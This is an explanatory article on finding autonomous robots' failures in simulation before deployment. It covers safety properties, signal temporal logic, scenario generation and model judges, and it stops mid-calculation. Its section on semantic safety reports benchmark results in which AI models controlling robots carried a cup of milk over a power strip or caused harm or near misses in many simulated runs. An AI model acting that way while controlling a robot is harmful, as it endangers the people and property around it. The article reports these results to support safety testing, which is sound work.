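# Finding failures of autonomous robots in simulation before deployment

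## Finding a robot's failures before it is deployed

Safety validation of autonomous robots means finding out how a robot can cause harm, and how often it will, before it goes into service. Engineers do much of this work in simulation. They run the robot's software in a computer model of the place where it will operate, vary what happens around it, and look for runs that end badly. Researchers developed many of the methods on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars, but they also apply to farm machines, drones and household robots.

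### Open environments

Most industrial robots work in places that engineers have arranged around them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the production line as designed to prevent surprises, with human supervisors to step in when one happens. A welding robot in a fenced cell adjusts its movements as it works, but only in ways its designers foresaw. The parts arrive in the same position, the lighting stays constant, and opening the gate cuts the power. An engineer can list what might go wrong in such a cell and test each possibility.

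An environment is *open* when its objects, people, terrain and events are too various to list in advance. On a farm track, a walker may step out from behind a hedge, or a week of rain may turn gravel into mud. In a mine, dust can hide the walls, and last month's map may no longer match the tunnel. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that household robots share their space with people, pets and everyday objects, and that software crashes and worn hardware cause further problems. On a city street, most of the moving objects have drivers who react to the robot. Most of these conditions are ordinary, but a designer may have thought of mud, low sun and a child behind a trailer separately without considering all three together.

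*ROBOGATE* (2026) observes that the main safety standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, give only limited guidance on how to validate a learned policy. A policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. So anyone testing a robot for an open environment has no ready list of situations to test and has to use a model that generates them, even though the model will leave some out.

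### The parts of a test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes all such tests with the same few parts. The *system under test* is the robot's software and the models of its sensors and body. The *environment* is everything else in the simulator. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary; the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples. The *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen during a run.

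The parts form a loop. At each time step the simulated sensors produce a reading, the software chooses an action, and the disturbance for that step enters: a person takes a pace, a wheel slips. The simulator computes the next state of the world and the loop starts again. When the run ends, the tester checks the whole sequence of states against the safety property. If the system and the environment stay fixed, the disturbances alone decide what happens, so one can write

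$$s = f(x),$$

where $x$ is the sequence of disturbances, $s$ the resulting sequence of states, and $f$ the simulator with the robot's software inside it. One concrete run, with its starting scene and everything that happens around the robot, is a *scenario*. A run that violates the safety property is a *failure*.

Because $x$ is a sequence, the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with its length. Ten options at each of twenty steps give $10^{20}$ scenarios. A single bad run is enough to refute a safety property, but good runs prove it only if they include every possible run. No finite run can refute a requirement that something good *eventually* happens, because it might still happen later.

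The last component is a *disturbance model*, $p(x)$, which assigns each disturbance a probability meant to match real operation. Testers build it from expert judgement or recorded data.

### A robot on a farm track

For example, a farm robot is driving along a track at 2 m/s when a person appears 3 m ahead and stands still. The safety property is that the robot must stop at least 0.5 m short of the person.

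Two things vary. One is the reaction delay $t$, the time between the person's appearance and the moment the brakes bite, which grows when dust or low sun makes the person hard to detect. The other is the braking $a$, in metres per second squared, which depends on the ground. During the delay the robot keeps its speed $v$ and covers $vt$. Then it slows down by $a$ every second, so it needs $v/a$ seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is $v/2$. It therefore covers another $v^2/2a$. The stopping distance is

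$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2t + \frac{2}{a}.$$

The robot has 2.5 m in which to stop, so its *safety margin*, the distance left over, is $2.5 - 2t - 2/a$ metres. A negative margin means a failure. With a delay $t$ of half a second and braking $a$ of 2 m/s², the robot stops after 2 m, leaving a margin of 0.5 m.

### Three tasks with three answers

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things a tester may want to know. *Falsification* is the search for any scenario in which the system fails:

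$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \text{ violates the safety property.}$$

The *most likely failure* is the failing scenario with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \text{ violates the safety property.}$$

The *failure probability* is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model fails:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates the safety property}\}\big].$$

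The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, so its average $\mathbb{E}$ over the disturbance model is the share of runs that fail.

Suppose that the delay on the farm track takes one of three values and the ground is in one of three conditions, independently of each other. Their probabilities, shown in brackets, are invented. The table gives the safety margin in each of the nine scenarios.

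| Reaction delay | Dry, 4 m/s² (80%) | Wet, 2 m/s² (15%) | Mud, 1 m/s² (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (90%) | 1.6 m | 1.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s (9%) | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 0.9 s (1%) | 0.2 m | −0.3 m | −1.3 m |

Three scenarios fail, and finding any one of them is enough for falsification. A search for the lowest margin will end in the bottom right corner of the table, where the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches the person. This is the worst failure and also the rarest, at 1% × 5%, or 5 runs in 10,000. The most likely failure is the medium delay on mud, at 45 in 10,000. The failure probability is the sum of all three (45 + 15 + 5), or 65 in 10,000.

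An engineer would act differently on each answer. Better tyres that raise the braking on mud to 1.5 m/s² remove the most likely failure and reduce the failure probability to 20 in 10,000. All the remaining failures come from slow detection, which better tyres can't fix. Falsification ignores $p(x)$, so it can return failures that would never happen on the farm. For example, the robot fails on ice with braking of 0.5 m/s² even with no delay, and a search allowed to try ice will quickly find this failure, which is irrelevant if the farm never freezes.

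### Running the system or proving things about it

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. In *black-box testing*, the tester only applies disturbances to the system and observes the resulting run, so the software's owner has to provide very little. The Stanford AI Lab describes a study in which testers found failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system even though they could not see the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of its random-number generator.

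*Formal verification* proves that a mathematical model of the system satisfies the property for every input in a stated range, or produces a counterexample. For the farm robot, the proof can be done by hand if we assume that the delay never exceeds 0.6 s and the braking never drops below 2 m/s². The margin shrinks as the delay grows and as the braking weakens, so the worst case has both at their limits. The margin is then 2.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.3 m, so no run in the range fails. This calculation covers infinitely many scenarios, which testing can't do. But it proves only that the formula is safe, and the formula no longer describes the robot if the real brakes fade on a slope.

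The hand proof is easy because the margin moves in only one direction with each input. A neural network's output can both rise and fall as an input increases, so a verification program has to bound the output over whole regions of input and keep splitting the regions where its bounds are too loose. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural network verification an open problem. One of the competition's standard test cases is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Another uses vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network, which its organisers cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification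 tractable.

Size is not the only obstacle, since the competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The narrowness of the question matters as much. For that classifier, the question is whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change the label. A test case from indoor robotics checks whether a label stays the same under camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot on a track covers two metres every second, and each of its decisions changes what its cameras will show next, so a guarantee about one picture is much weaker than a guarantee about a run. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) identify the transformer and diffusion models behind many current robot policies as a bottleneck for verification. They find that falsification scales better to realistic robots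 and needs fewer assumptions, but does not provide a guarantee.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, keep some of the guarantee by splitting the policy in two, because they consider it infeasible to verify a large end-to-end policy with current tools. A large network interprets images and instructions and passes a short summary to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and picks the action. They verify only the small network, and they require it to act safely whatever summary it receives. Where the proof fails, a runtime check replaces unsafe actions. This combination produced no safety violations in their three simulated domains. It looks like a good design for hazards that a distance reading captures, but it assumes the readings are accurate. If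 tall grass hides a person from the scanner, the small network receives readings that show a clear path, and the robot can drive on without breaking any verified rule.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) raises a different objection to verification, which is that nobody can say exactly what "correct" driving is. For example, it is unclear whether a car drives correctly if it runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck and nobody is harmed. The paper therefore estimates the probability of a dangerous outcome instead of trying to prove correctness. Black-box testing still needs someone to decide which outcomes count as dangerous, but a distance or a collision is much easier to define than good driving.

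### Why ordinary testing is too slow

Rare failures take a very long time to find if the robot is tested as a black box by running it in the field until it fails. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, and it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. Those miles are informative about injuries, which are far more common than deaths, but the evidence came after deployment, when passengers and passers-by were already exposed to the risk. A maker of farm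 robots also has no such fleet. Nor can developers stage the dangerous cases, since *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that systematically testing scenarios in which robots may harm people is neither ethical nor legal.

Testing in simulation removes the danger, but finding failures with random runs is still slow. On the farm track, 9,935 of every 10,000 random runs would end safely, and a mature system fails far less often than that. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the problem to two causes that make each other worse: critical events are rare, and the space of situations that contains them has many dimensions. This has led to interest in searches that use each run to choose the next one, and there is some evidence from practice that they help. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that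 engineers used a search tool called Surrealist on industrial robots, and all of them rated it effective at uncovering failures they had not known about. These ratings come from a questionnaire, and the performance figures from the deployment are confidential, so the evidence shows that practitioners find the tool useful but not how many failures it finds.

A directed search also makes it more urgent to ask whether the simulator is right, because a search that hunts for failures will find the simulator's errors as readily as the robot's. *Safety in Embodied AI* warns that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail to carry over to the real world. For that reason the work begins well before the search and ends with real trials:

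1. Define failure.
2. Describe the environment and its disturbances.
3. Check the simulator against reality.
4. Search for failures.
5. Diagnose what the search found.
6. Estimate how often failure will occur.
7. Correct the estimate with real trials.

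## Stating what counts as a failure

The tester must first turn a goal such as "do not hurt anyone" into something a computer can check. A simulator has variables for positions, speeds, angles and contact forces, but not for hurt, so the safety property must be stated in terms of those variables. The obvious statement is often wrong. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America give the example of "never crash", which is not a sufficient requirement for a car because another driver can always ram it. A more useful requirement is "never crash unless", followed by an exact description of the exception.

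### Signal temporal logic

Testers often write safety properties in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Nickovic defined it for chip design, in a thesis on checking simulations of circuits that mix analogue and digital parts. The simplest statements compare one quantity with a number. Larger statements are built from these using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and three operators that deal with time.

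*Always*, written □, requires a statement to hold at every moment of a time window. On the farm track, let $d$ be the distance along the track from the robot to the person, counted as negative once the robot has passed the spot where the person stands. If a run lasts ten seconds, keeping the distance is

$$\Box_{[0,10]}\,(d \ge 0.5).$$

*Eventually*, written ◇, requires a statement to hold at some moment in the window. If $v$ is the robot's speed, $\Diamond_{[0,5]}(v \le 0.01)$ means that the robot nearly stops within five seconds. Without the deadline, a finite run could never show that the requirement was violated.

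*Until*, written $\mathcal{U}$, requires one statement to remain true up to the moment another becomes true. For example, once the robot has stopped, it should stay still until the person has left the track. The usual definition also requires the person to leave before the run ends, so a robot that stays still for the whole run fails if the person doesn't leave. To avoid this, a tester has to add "or the robot stays still throughout".

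The operators can be nested and combined. Corso and colleagues give the rule that, to avoid a near mid-air collision, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The rule is written $\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$, where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet.

### Computing the safety margin

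A formula of this kind yields a number as well as a verdict. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out the standard definition, which builds the margin $\rho$ of a long formula from the margins of its parts. For statements $\varphi$ and $\psi$, a time $t$ and a window $I$ counted from $t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
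\rho(x \ge c,\; t) &= x(t) - c \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\; t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\Box_I\,\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,t') \\
\rho(\Diamond_I\,\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,t') \\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_I\,\psi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in t+I} \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\, \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)
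\end{aligned}
$$

"Always" takes the minimum over time because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the maximum because the condition needs to hold at only one. As before, a negative result means a failure.

On the farm track, the margin is the smallest value of $d - 0.5$ during the run. The table shows two runs with braking of 2 m/s² that differ only in reaction delay.

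| Seconds since the person appeared | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d - 0.5$ with a delay of 0.5 s | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $d - 0.5$ with a delay of 1.0 s | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The margins are +0.5 m and −0.5 m, matching the formula $2.5 - 2t - 2/a$. In the second run the robot stops where the person is standing. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that computes the margins, so nobody needs to program these rules from scratch.

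The number is useful because a pass-or-fail verdict alone can't guide a search until the first failure is found. Suppose a search begins on dry ground with a delay of 0.2 s, where the margin is 1.6 m. Increasing the delay to 0.5 s lowers the margin to 1.0 m, and wet ground lowers it further to 0.5 m. All three runs are safe, but the falling margin indicates which changes bring the robot closer to failure. For vehicles that must not collide, a common choice of number is their closest approach. Adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for likely failures step by step, also uses this distance in its reward.

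### Where the margin misleads a search

Sometimes the margin stays the same as the robot gets closer to failure, so it cannot guide the search. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies signal temporal logic to simulated robot arms, and one of its rules caps contact force at 200 newtons. An arm that touches nothing has a contact force of zero, so its margin is 200 N whether it misses the shelf by a centimetre or a metre. Contact force also gives little warning within a run. In the typical violating run on the benchmark's tabletop tasks, the force exceeded its limit for only one control step, whereas a tilted or displaced object usually stayed out of bounds for dozens of steps. Adding a quantity that changes before contact, such as the distance to the shelf, gives the search a signal to follow.

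The minimum also has kinks, because the worst moment can jump from one part of the run to another. Corso and colleagues point to smooth approximations as a remedy. A common one replaces the minimum of the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k x_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows. For the five readings of the safe run in the table, $k = 10$ gives 0.43 m. With $k = 2$ the result is −0.01 m, so a safe run looks like a failure. A tester can use the smooth version to steer the search but should use the exact one for the verdict.

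Mixed units cause a different problem. Zhang and colleagues consider a rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin at each moment is the larger of (4,000 − revolutions) and (speed − 20). At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 5, the margin is the larger of 1,000 and −15, so it doesn't reflect that the speed is already below 20. Counting revolutions per hour would worsen the problem by making the first number sixty times larger, even though the car behaves the same.

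The same problem arises for the farm robot if a tester joins its first two requirements with "and". A halted robot satisfies $v \le 0.01$ with a margin of at most 0.01, so every run that halts in time and keeps its distance comfortably gets a combined margin of 0.01. A run that stops with 1.6 m to spare then gets the same margin as one that stops with 0.5 m to spare.

One remedy is to divide each quantity by its range, but Corso and colleagues note that the range may not be known beforehand. Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison by working on one part of the formula at a time. Their program uses a multi-armed bandit method, which spends more runs on whichever part has recently yielded the larger drop in margin, relative to that part's own scale. Changing the units made almost no difference to its performance. Working on one part at a time is easy to justify when the parts are joined by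 "and", since breaking either part breaks the whole formula, but harder when they are joined by "or", because both parts must fail at the same moment.

Finally, a robot that never moves satisfies most safety properties. On the track, it would keep a margin of 2.5 m forever. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks and found something similar. GR00T, the policy with the fewest unsafe final states, completed only 11% of its tasks, and the paper suggests that it rarely got far enough to leave anything in a dangerous position. The paper's main measure is therefore the share of runs that are both successful and safe. Across all four policies this share was 10%, compared with a raw success rate of 34%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Reporting success and safety separately is probably better than adding "and finishes the job" to the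 safety property, because a search for violations of the combined property would return many runs in which the robot was merely slow.

### Severity

A safety property does not distinguish between mild and severe violations. Of the 65 failing runs in 10,000 on the farm track, 15 stop 20 cm short of the person, 45 stop just as they touch the person, and 5 hit the person at 1.3 m/s. The margin ranks these correctly only because $d$ can be negative. Many simulators report the gap between two bodies, which cannot go below zero, so a gentle touch and a collision both get a margin of −0.5 m. A tester who cares about injury should also record the speed at impact.

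In their work on household robots, Nguyen and colleagues define the impact of a breakdown as the probability that it leads to a harmful interaction multiplied by the severity of that interaction. A robot that may drop a cup should therefore keep further away from people when the cup holds hot coffee than when it holds iced water. Someone has to choose the severities, and that choice can change which failures matter most. If a touch on the track counts as 1 and a 1.3 m/s collision as 100, the 5 collisions outweigh the 45 touches by more than ten to one, but if a collision counts as 5, the touches outweigh the collisions.

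Fan and colleagues put severity on a common scale. They divide the depth of each violation by a fixed amount and cap the result at 1:

$$\text{depth} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{\Delta}\right).$$

For contact force, $\Delta$ is 200 N, so a force of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. A held object scores 1 at a tilt of 30°, twice the 15° limit. These anchor points are conventions, and a score of 1 for tilt does not mean the same harm as a score of 1 for force. The scale still adds information that a count of unsafe successes misses, since the policy with the fewest unsafe successes on the kitchen tasks had the highest average severity.

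People also find it harder to judge how severe a failure is than whether one occurred. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked each of 914 clips used to evaluate video models of robots. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.74 on whether a failure had occurred and 0.58 on how severe it was. For clips longer than 80 seconds, agreement on severity fell to 0.46.

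### Failures that no robot could have avoided

Even with perfect reactions and dry ground, the farm robot needs half a metre to stop. If a person appears less than a metre ahead, it violates its safety property whatever the software does. A search that can vary where the person appears will quickly find such cases, but the engineer learns nothing from them about the software's reactions.

One way to exclude unavoidable failures is to write the exception into the formula, so that the robot must keep its distance only if the person appears at least a metre ahead. Another is to restrict the disturbances. Corso and colleagues mention a study that penalised scenarios in which other drivers broke traffic laws. Both remedies can exclude too much, since real drivers do break the law. Whether a failure is avoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. If a person steps out 80 cm ahead of a robot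 already travelling at 2 m/s, the failure is unavoidable. If the scenario starts earlier, the robot could have avoided it by slowing beside the hedge to 1 m/s, a speed from which it stops in 12.5 cm.

Luo and colleagues keep a task only if a robot can complete it safely in at least one way. Fan and colleagues score existing tasks, and in one of them, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. The violation may have been unavoidable because the task requires contact and the rule is too strict, or all the policies may have learned the same bad habit. Somebody has to look at the runs to find out which.

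### Hazards that resist formulas

If a robot closes a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard, it will break the screen without colliding with anyone or exceeding a speed limit. A tester could write a rule about scissors and laptops, but would then need one for pens, chargers and teaspoons. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for such common-sense constraints, which are too numerous to list. Its examples of violations include putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Whether an action counts as a failure also depends on context, since cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

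Their benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model recognises these hazards. To build it, they had AI models add dangers to photographs of ordinary homes and offices, and turn hospital injury reports into short scenes. The model under test receives a scene as text or an image, along with a proposed instruction, and classifies the instruction as undesirable or not. People voted on the right answers for 1,140 of the instructions. The best result, 84.3% agreement, came from a model with a list of written safety rules in its prompt.

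Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, adding video and questions about severity. The leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury in a written scene 92% of the time, but the best of them was right only 74% of the time when asked how a given action would affect the risk. GPT-5 was much worse at recognising the risk in videos than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury differed from the human answer by an average of 0.75 seconds. The farm robot covers 1.5 m in that time. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but the benchmark leaves out scenes on which its human raters disagreed, so real scenes may be harder.

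A model that recognises a hazard in a quiz may still fail to avoid it while controlling an arm. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a further successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had current models carry out 92 household tasks in simulation and 13 on a real arm. Without added safeguards, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip on the real arm. In simulation it caused harm or a near miss in 11% of runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 61%. A low harm rate could mislead here too, because a commercial robot-control service tested on a smaller set of tasks caused no harm but completed only 28% of its runs safely and successfully.

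### Models as judges

Zhu and colleagues judged their runs by hand, which is impractical for a search that produces many thousands of them. Many testers therefore use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge from a video whether each run failed. They can use the same method to judge scenes generated by a video model for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

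Such judges have improved, although the studies test them on different tasks. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people on whether a real robot had completed its task in 78 of 100 clips. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) tested whether newer models could spot physical violations in generated videos, such as a body passing through a solid object. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of the violations that people had marked, and 78% of the videos it flagged contained real violations. GPT-6 Astra found 81%, and 92% of its flags were correct. Two open-weight models missed more than 40% of the violations.

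These figures would look worse in a search for rare failures. About one video in six in that sample contained a violation, and the published figures imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. With the same error rates on 10,000 random runs of the farm robot, it would catch 59 of the 65 failures and flag about 500 safe runs, so roughly nine flags in ten would be false.

Code that checks the simulator's record of positions and contacts does better than a model judge where somebody can write it. Luo and colleagues wrote such checks for all 97 of their tasks, including some that seem to depend on common sense. In one task, a coffee can is propping up a bottle, and the check requires the can to stay in place until the bottle is safe. On 240 videos, the checks found 99% of the violations that people saw, and 96% of their flags were correct. This suggests writing checks wherever the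 simulator exposes the relevant quantities, and using a model judge for the remaining hazards, with a person reviewing what it flags.

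## Describing the situations the robot may meet

After defining failure, the tester needs a description of the environment that a computer can search. A real farm has slopes, dogs, parked trailers and people who change their minds. Nobody can copy a whole farm into a simulator, so someone has to decide which parts may vary and by how much. On the farm track, only the reaction delay and the braking vary.

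### Lists, ranges and generated scenes

The simplest description is a fixed list of scenarios. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes one from mining, a set of storyboards for cases such as tailgating, a blind approach and a pedestrian walking into the work area. Engineers can rerun a list after every software update and compare the results, but it contains only what its writers imagined or recorded. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that scenarios drawn up by experts may not resemble real traffic, while a catalogue extracted from recordings can only be as complete as the recordings.

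A parameterised scene replaces the fixed numbers with ranges. "A person stands 3 m ahead" becomes "a person stands 1 to 10 m ahead", so one description covers infinitely many scenarios. A search can also change the scenario gradually, which is impossible with a list of unrelated cases. The structure stays fixed, though, so changing the distance can't put a second person on the track.

Procedural generation varies the structure too. A program builds each scene from rules, for instance by raising random hills, scattering rocks and running a hedge along the path. According to the survey *3D Scene Generation* (2025), such methods dominate robot simulation, although the library of 3D models limits their variety. For example, a generator with no model of a fallen power cable cannot place one across the track. Random placement also produces nonsensical scenes. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020)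 point out in *Scenic*, if a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap.

### A language for scenarios

The programming language Scenic lets a tester state which scenes make sense and how likely each one is. The program below describes a walker stepping out from behind a hedge. It assumes a small library that defines the robot, the hedge, the walker and the ground.

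```
ego = new FarmRobot on track
hedge = new Hedge on leftVerge
walker = new Walker left of hedge by Range(0.2, 1), with behavior CrossTrack()
require (not ego can see walker) until (distance to walker) < 3
```

The first line puts the robot at a random point on the track, and the second puts a hedge at a random point on the verge. The third places the walker 0.2 to 1 m behind the hedge and makes them cross the track. The last line requires that the robot can't see the walker until they are less than 3 m apart. Scenic discards any run that breaks this requirement and draws another. A tester can also write a soft requirement, which has to hold with some minimum probability, or a behaviour that depends on the robot, such as having the walker wait until the robot comes within 15 m.

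Adding a requirement changes how likely each situation is. This program generates only encounters in which something hides the walker, so the robot's failure rate in these runs is not the rate to expect across all encounters on the farm.

Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) extended the Scenic language to three dimensions in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. The earlier version treated a robot vacuum cleaner under a table as a collision and ignored objects that block the view. They generated furnished rooms with up to 16 toys on the floor and required the vacuum to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys, and 44% of the runs with 16 toys failed. That figure depends on where the program scatters the toys, so the rate could be quite different in a home where they pile up in one corner.

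### Replaying and editing recorded events

A tester can also start from a real event. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* explains that the original drone version of the search tool Surrealist adjusts simulated obstacles until the simulated flight matches a logged one, then changes the obstacles to make the flight harder. For the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal, the engineers skipped the reconstruction and drew five starting scenes by hand, based on real tasks such as walking down narrow corridors. Surrealist then varied these scenes to make one experimental navigation algorithm fail, and that algorithm succeeded in only 40.3% of the resulting tests. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of them, but it had an advantage because the search had targeted the first algorithm's weaknesses.

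A single Scenic command adds random noise to the position and heading of any object in a recorded scene. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program as a query to find matching scenes in labelled recordings.

Edited recordings stay realistic as long as they stay close to the original, so they cover only situations similar to ones that have already happened. The people in them also don't react to the robot. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a pedestrian who jumped aside in the recording will still jump at the same moment.

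### Scenarios from language models

Language models can translate a written account into a scenario. *ScenicRules* (2026) used one to turn collision reports into Scenic programs, and found that minor errors persisted, mostly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) reviews an experiment on 100 crash cases in which 9% of the generated programs compiled when the model received no examples. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, 90% compiled. Today's models probably do better, but a program that compiles may still show the wrong crash, so *Chat2Scenic* (2026) scores each program's meaning separately from whether it compiles. *SR-Platform* (2026) turns a plain-language description into a complete industrial workspace that a physics simulator can run.

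A language model can also invent scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that does this on a laptop. The simulated robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles, which it senses with seven laser beams. One model (Qwen3-Coder) reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the requirements, and writes four layouts at a time. Another (Nemotron 3) criticises them, the first model revises them, and ordinary code checks the format. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles, the system prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts unlike its recent ones.

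The robot was tested on 512 of the language model's layouts and 512 from each of two random generators. It succeeded in about 80% of its runs on the random layouts, but succeeded less often and collided more on the language model's. The worst of the language model's layouts surrounded the starting point with a dense cluster of obstacles, and 50 runs on it produced 89 collisions and 15 timeouts.

It is less clear that the language model was good at designing difficult layouts. It generally chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random generators chose between 1 and 10 or between 5 and 10 obstacles, and between 1 and 20 tiles. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowding alone, and a random generator fixed at 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a more informative comparison. The model also covered less of the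 room, placing obstacles mainly along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using it alongside random generation, which seems right. Their obstacles never move, so the results don't cover people who cross the robot's path.

### Choosing what to vary

Whichever format they use, testers usually get the variables from hazard analysis, the systematic study of how a system could cause harm. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that control the system. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if the controller omits it, gives it when it shouldn't, or gives it too early, too late or for the wrong length of time. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that this method also uncovers accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact badly.

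The farm robot's command to brake can be unsafe because it comes too late or lasts for too short a time. The track example already varies the reaction delay, which accounts for the first case. In the second, the robot starts to brake, loses sight of the person behind a trailer and drives on. Neither the delay nor the braking covers this case, so the tester has to add a variable for how long the person stays in view. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) feeds a list of such unsafe commands directly into a scenario generator.

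Felske and colleagues find missing variables by comparing the machine's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its maker intends it to work, with a set of scenarios. They build the scenarios in seven layers, from the shape of the ground to the farm work itself. In their example, an autonomous tractor cultivates stubble fields, and the scenarios include a steep field, snow on the ground and a very tall person half hidden by crop residue, whom the software might mistake for a tree. They exclude all three from the domain. Excluding steep slopes and snow is reasonable because the farmer can leave the tractor in the shed. But a tall person can still walk into the field, so the tester should keep that scenario.

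### Counting what has been tried

*Situation coverage* is the share of possible combinations of chosen conditions that the tests have included. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies it to a simulated drone that surveys a mine. It uses five conditions with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. This gives $2^5 = 32$ situations. The program picks a situation at random, marks it as covered, flies the drone, and checks that it avoids collisions and slows down near people. In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to get around a corner but then hit a bar.

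Random picking fills the grid slowly, because it keeps returning to situations it has already tried. On average it takes

$$32\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{32}\right) \approx 130$$

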